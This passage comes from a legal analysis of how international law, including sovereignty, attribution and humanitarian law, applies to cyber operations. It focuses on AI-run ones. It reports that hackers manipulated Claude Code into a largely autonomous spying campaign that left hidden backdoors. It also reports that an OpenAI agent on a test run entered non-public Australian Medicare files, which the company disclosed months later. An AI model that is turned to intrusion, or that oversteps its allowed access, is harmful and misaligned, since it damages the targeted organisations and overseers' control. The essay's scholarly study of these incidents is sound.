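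Jeff Biller of the US Air Force Academy is less encouraging. In the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), he concludes that during 2025 states kept affirming that IHL applies to cyber operations but declined to explain how. They did not converge on whether a loss of function or the corruption of data is an attack. His description seems right for most governments, though Ukraine's paper and the more detailed positions of earlier years are exceptions.

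Biller also sees a motive for keeping the rules on data unclear. In wartime, states increasingly use cyber operations that avoid physical destruction so that they can say they have not attacked anything, and clearer rules would take that freedom away. But stealth has other uses, and governments might choose such operations regardless of the law. Liis Vihul, who managed the 2017 edition, similarly told the e-Governance Academy that "for some, ambiguity preserves flexibility."

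### From the UN working group to the Global Mechanism

States have also argued about the law at the United Nations, in a working group open to all members that met from 2021 to 2025. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) describes two camps. The European Union, Australia, Japan and others wanted to work out how existing law applies. Russia, Iran, Cuba and others wanted new binding rules, and Russia circulated an outline of a treaty. A few states, such as Brazil, saw no contradiction between the two approaches.

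War was the most sensitive subject. Thirteen states from several continents, including Brazil, Senegal and Germany, submitted a paper on how international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to cyber operations. China and Russia replied that there was no consensus on the matter.

All members agreed on a final report in July 2025. By Biller's account, it reaffirmed that international law, including IHL, applies, but stressed that IHL applies only in armed conflict and warned against using it to legitimise conflict. It treated the legal questions mainly as a matter for further discussion, training and voluntary statements. The report therefore gives the editors useful evidence that the law applies, but almost none about what it requires. The meetings did prompt some governments to publish positions. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand, New Zealand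 and South Korea released theirs shortly before the last session.

The report also created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. States discussed international law on the third day, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. But legal disagreements may get little time, because neither of the mechanism's two thematic groups is devoted to the law. One deals with new threats to critical infrastructure, and the other with helping states protect it and carry out what the UN has already agreed.

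### How to restate law that most states have not discussed

More than 150 of the UN's 193 members have no national position of their own. According to the International Law Commission, a state's silence can count as acceptance of a customary rule only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A state whose foreign ministry has no specialist in cyber law was arguably unable to react. It is also unclear whether a position paper from France or Israel calls for a response from Fiji. Maddern reports from Mačák's study that a state with a position can explain how much weight it should have, but a silent state has no comparable way to explain its silence.

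The manual's method makes the second problem, disagreement, harder to see. The experts adopted view 1 in Rule 92 because it was the only one they all accepted. If the new group also requires unanimity, it will probably adopt the same narrow rule, even if most of the states that have spoken prefer a broader one. The commentary would then have to record which governments hold which view. In 2017 "the majority" meant most of the experts. If the editors now apply the term to states, they will have to specify whether they mean most of the 37 or most of the world's states.

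## How do the rules apply when AI runs a cyber operation?

No text of the new edition is public, so any answer has to rely on the 2017 rules and what lawyers have written since. Most of those lawyers think the 2017 rules also apply to AI operations. A government that sends an AI system into another country's computers is responsible for the results, much as if its own staff had done the work. The rules are far less useful when a private company's AI breaks in somewhere without anyone intending it, as happened in Australia in June 2026.

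Four features of AI matter to lawyers. It can make a cyber operation faster and larger, it can change its method during the operation, and people supervise it less closely. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024), a paper for the Australian Army, adds that people still control such a system, even one that learns, but they do so beforehand, when they build it and set its goal.

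### Whose operation is it?

AI does not change the test for attribution, though it may make it harder to find evidence of who launched an operation. Rule 15 covers a state's own organs, such as its armed forces and intelligence agencies, and Rule 17 covers private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Both rules depend on the relationship between the state and the people running the operation, which does not change with the software they use. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, gives the example of a military unit that uses an autonomous tool. The operation is attributable to the state even if nobody in the unit could have foreseen what the tool would do.

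Nuno Marques, a researcher at Leeds Beckett University, points out that a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions, so a government could not escape responsibility by pleading that its AI disobeyed. On Schmitt's view, the plea fails at an earlier step, because software that people programmed and decided to use is not a legal actor that could disobey anyone.

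State responsibility is harder to determine for ordinary contractors, because the rule on exceeded authority covers only state organs and bodies that exercise governmental powers. If a ministry hires private hackers to copy some files and their AI agent wrecks the server instead, the state's responsibility would probably depend on whether the damage was incidental to the job or clearly outside it.

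### Does it matter what the state intended?

Under the 2017 commentary, which Haataja quotes, an operation with the prohibited consequences violates sovereignty even if the state did not intend them. If a state uses an autonomous tool only to map a foreign network for espionage, and the tool unexpectedly damages the network, the state has violated sovereignty.

Intervention is different because it requires an intent to coerce. Schmitt imagines a state that steals vaccine research during a pandemic. The laboratories shut down to check whether their data is intact, and the vaccine arrives late. How a country responds to a pandemic is for that country to decide, and the theft disrupts its response. But the state that steals the research wants the data, not the delay, so on Schmitt's analysis it does not intervene. It may still violate sovereignty, since managing a pandemic is a governmental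 function.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake should excuse a state. Marko Milanovic, now Schmitt's co-editor, has noted that in human rights law and IHL an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts can do so. Schmitt would not extend the excuse to sovereignty, because the victim would then bear the harm from someone else's error. He adds that the less control a state keeps over its operation, the more sensible it is for that state to carry the risk. Marques, who writes mainly about the use of force, would hold states responsible for consequences that were reasonably foreseeable. The two approaches differ only over harm that nobody could have foreseen, which is hard for a government to claim when it releases software designed to adapt. Marques leaves little room for such claims, since he counts harm from inadequate testing and from well-known ways of tampering with AI as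 foreseeable.

### When a tool spreads beyond its target

Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges in Iran and also spread to computers in other countries, where it did nothing. Whether it violated those countries' sovereignty depends on which state's view of the law is applied. France and Iran appear to treat any unauthorised entry as a violation. New Zealand does not, and the United Kingdom would object only to force or coercion.

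Haataja then imagines an "AI Stuxnet" whose makers tell it to disrupt the Iranian plant and leave it to work out how. If it wrecked machinery in a third country, its makers' state would have used force against that country, because the ban on force does not require intent either. This would not count as intervention, because the state did not intend to coerce that country. The legal result would be the same if the real Stuxnet had caused the damage, but the AI version would be more likely to cause it. Stuxnet's makers wrote it for the exact equipment in the Iranian plant, so it was harmless elsewhere, while a system that devises its own method might not be.

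Spill-over is a particular problem for automatic "hack-backs", in which a system under attack strikes the attacker's computers without waiting for a person. A state may justify this as a countermeasure only against the state that wronged it, so the justification does not cover computers disabled in a third country. The system must also identify the right state. Most of the 2017 experts thought that a state that takes countermeasures on a mistaken assessment does so at its own risk. A state should also normally give notice first, which is impossible with an instant response. France, the Netherlands and others would waive notice when a warning would defeat the purpose.

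Necessity is a broader justification, available when a state faces a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest and has no other way to protect it. The state need not know who is behind the operation, and it may harm an innocent country as long as it does not seriously impair that country's essential interests. But Schmitt points out that the software might have to judge which interests are essential, and that international law does not define the term well.

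### A spying campaign run largely by AI

Two recent incidents test these rules. The analysis of both is inferred from the 2017 rules and later scholarship, not a finding by a court, a government or the Tallinn experts.

On 13 November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers had tricked its Claude Code tool into spying on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account, in which people chose the targets and Claude did much of the rest with minimal supervision.

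Legal attribution to China depends on the hackers' relationship to the state, because "state-sponsored" is not a legal test. If they work for a Chinese intelligence agency, Rule 15 attributes the campaign to China. If they are private, Rule 17 requires instructions, direction or control, and on Jensen's strict reading China could supply the tools and pick the targets without meeting that test. Neither rule depends on how much of the work Claude did. Claude was the hackers' tool, even though a company had built it and tried to prevent this use.

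If China was responsible, it is still hard to say which rule it broke. Espionage is not unlawful in itself, most of the 2017 experts saw no violation in copying files from abroad, and the hackers apparently coerced nobody. On that majority view, a state could use an AI system to copy files from dozens of organisations without breaking any rule. Claude also left hidden ways back into the systems, which altered them slightly, but the experts could not agree on whether effects milder than a loss of function violate sovereignty. France or the African Union would call the break-in itself a violation. If Claude had accidentally ruined equipment at a chemical company, the state responsible would have violated sovereignty even if it had only wanted documents.

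### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI got into an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent was on a test run, researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI said the agent reached aggregate statistics and file names. The government said the agent opened both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the files were not believed to contain personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The company apologised in its statement *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

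Nobody has suggested that a state directed the agent. Rule 15 does not apply because OpenAI is a private company, and Rule 17 does not apply without instructions, direction or control from a government. So no state violated Australia's sovereignty, even on the broadest view of sovereignty, because the rule binds states and not companies. If a foreign ministry had been running the same agent for the same research, the intrusion would have been that state's act under Rule 15, and the African Union would regard it as unlawful even though no official wanted it.

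That leaves due diligence, and the obvious state to consider is the United States, where OpenAI is based. Even if the duty is binding, which states dispute, Australia would have a weak case. It would have to show that the agent ran on American territory or on infrastructure controlled by the American government. It would also have to show that the United States knew or should have known about the operation, and there is no public evidence of either in June. A state has no duty to monitor its networks, and by September there was nothing left to stop. The 2017 rule also covers only operations with serious adverse consequences for the other state, and Albanese called the direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

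If a second breach of the same kind occurred, Australia could argue more easily that the United States should have known about it, because OpenAI has now admitted that its agents entered foreign government websites during testing. But the duty as the 2017 experts framed it concerns particular operations, not a general risk that agents will misbehave. If the United States did breach the duty, Australia could in principle take countermeasures, though they would be an excessive response to some leaked file names.

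Australia turned to its own law instead. In November its government announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. It also accepted a review's recommendations, including one for a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposed offence resembles due diligence but avoids its main obstacles, because it applies to the company directly and the prosecution would not have to prove that anyone knew of the particular intrusion. Enforcing it against an American company may be difficult.

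### One piece of malware, two views of the law

In wartime, the first question is whether an operation is an attack, and the use of AI does not resolve the existing dispute over what counts as one. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy illustrate the consequences with two hypothetical allies, A and B, that use the same malware against a common enemy. The malware finds targets and adapts to them without human help. Several military systems stop working, the failures spread to civilian systems, and the population suffers severely. A considers this an attack, while B considers it an ordinary military operation.

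Both allies accept a duty to take constant care to spare civilians. A also accepts the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, but B does not think these bind it here, even though its malware does the same damage as A's.

Ordinary malware could divide the allies in the same way. Pouw and Pijpers worry that AI makes the division more dangerous, because states could use AI to get the greatest effect from operations designed to stay just below the threshold of an attack. A might also be tempted to let B launch the operation. In September 2025 the Lieber Institute led a panel at a symposium on cyber and international law that the CCDCOE helped to organise. The institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) reports that the panel warned states not to outsource their legal obligations to allies.

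### What a commander must foresee

In peacetime, a state violates another's sovereignty even if it did not expect its software to do what it did. But in war, the rule on proportionality depends on the civilian harm an attacker expects, not the harm that follows. A commander who reasonably expected little civilian harm has not broken that rule, however bad the result, so the unpredictability of AI could become an excuse.

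The excuse has two limits. First, IHL prohibits weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and malware that might spread anywhere comes close to that description. Second, expectations must be reasonable. The September panel concluded that the more a state relies on AI, the more it must do beforehand to allow for the AI's errors, including protecting its data against tampering.

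Additional Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If malware picks a server by itself, it may be unclear whether anyone decided to attack it. Pouw and Pijpers observe that people are generally involved in planning, but their oversight weakens when the system selects targets and acts on them. The most sensible reading is that whoever authorises the launch decides upon all the attacks that follow, because otherwise the duty would fall on nobody. That person would have to take precautions in advance for targets they have not seen. The panel added that commanders must watch for signs that a system is behaving in unintended ways and judge whether its use is still lawful.

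Participants at a late 2025 workshop of the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy noted that fast operations leave fewer feasible precautions, so relying on an AI system's output without checking it may sometimes be reasonable. This argument is persuasive for a defender whose network is already under attack, but much less so for an attacker, who could have chosen a slower tool.

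### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use. Lawyers do this before the weapon enters service, but a system that learns may behave differently afterwards. A review would have to examine how far the system can change, since its behaviour during testing is limited evidence of how it will behave later.

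Some cyber tools may never be reviewed. The United States is not a party to the treaty but reviews weapons under its own policies, and under its military manual, not every cyber capability is a weapon. The September panel cited a Pentagon directive that requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons, including when they are modified. But Haataja points out that the directive excludes autonomous systems for cyberspace operations. An AI hacking tool is therefore covered only by the general policy, which applies only if someone classifies the tool as a weapon.

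### When engineers become targets

Armed forces buy much of their AI from companies, whose engineers may then work alongside soldiers. Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the Red Cross's test, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other.

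Most participants in the late-2025 workshop thought that an engineer who no longer controls or oversees an AI tool has stopped taking part, even if the tool is still running. They compared the engineer to a civilian who plants a roadside bomb and leaves. The exception is someone the enemy expects to do it again.

The participants disagreed about engineers who stay to maintain a system. Some thought such engineers lose protection from attack only while they modify or retrain it. Others thought they lose it for as long as they are available to do so, which could mean the whole length of their contract. Under the second view, a contract clause about technical support would make an engineer a lawful target even while asleep. The first view protects engineers better, but the enemy would seldom know when an engineer was modifying or retraining the system. Most participants thought location was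 irrelevant, so an engineer working in a neutral country could also lose protection, although a strike there would raise a separate problem of sovereignty.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

The September panel concluded that AI makes existing duties more complex but may not change how the law applies. Many at the workshop agreed, saying that AI brings "a different degree, but not a different kind" of cyber operation, because the range of possible effects is the same. Schmitt similarly called the difficulties "dilemmas of fact, not law" in 2020, and Haataja found that AI raises the risk of breaking the rules but creates no new legal issues. (The workshop's report dates it to 12 and 13 November 2025, while the Lieber Manual's page gives October. November seems right, since the report mentions Anthropic's announcement on the 13th.)

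This agreement is less impressive because its sources are connected. The Lieber Institute led the panel and published both reports, Schmitt holds a post there, and Pouw and Pijpers helped to organise the workshop. Some workshop participants also dissented, arguing that AI was developing too fast for anyone to predict its implications, that the number of operations might exceed states' capacity to cope, and that lawyers should revisit their conclusions as the technology changed.

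Events in 2026 lend the dissenters some support. Information Age reports that in October several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Attackers can search for flaws in the same way, and they don't need their own tools to use AI. The hackers in Anthropic's case used a commercial product, and the Lieber Institute describes a North Korean group that allegedly used ChatGPT to forge South Korean military identity cards and deceive researchers and journalists.

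The 2017 rules already cover all of these effects. If an army used a commercial AI model to break into a foreign power company, Rule 15 would apply as it would to a team of human hackers. Easy access to such models matters because most of these rules bind only states. When a serious operation required an intelligence service, there was usually a state to hold responsible. If a small private group can run one with a product it has bought, there may be no such state, and the victim would have to rely on the rules on due diligence.

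The Medicare breach goes further because no person chose to break in. Accidental harm is not new, but Stuxnet's creators meant to sabotage something, whereas OpenAI's staff wanted research on medicines. The law can address breaches by a state's own AI agents, since sovereignty does not depend on intent, but it has almost no answer for a company's agents. "Degree, not kind" therefore describes well what AI changes for governments that run cyber operations, but it is a poor description of what changes for their victims.
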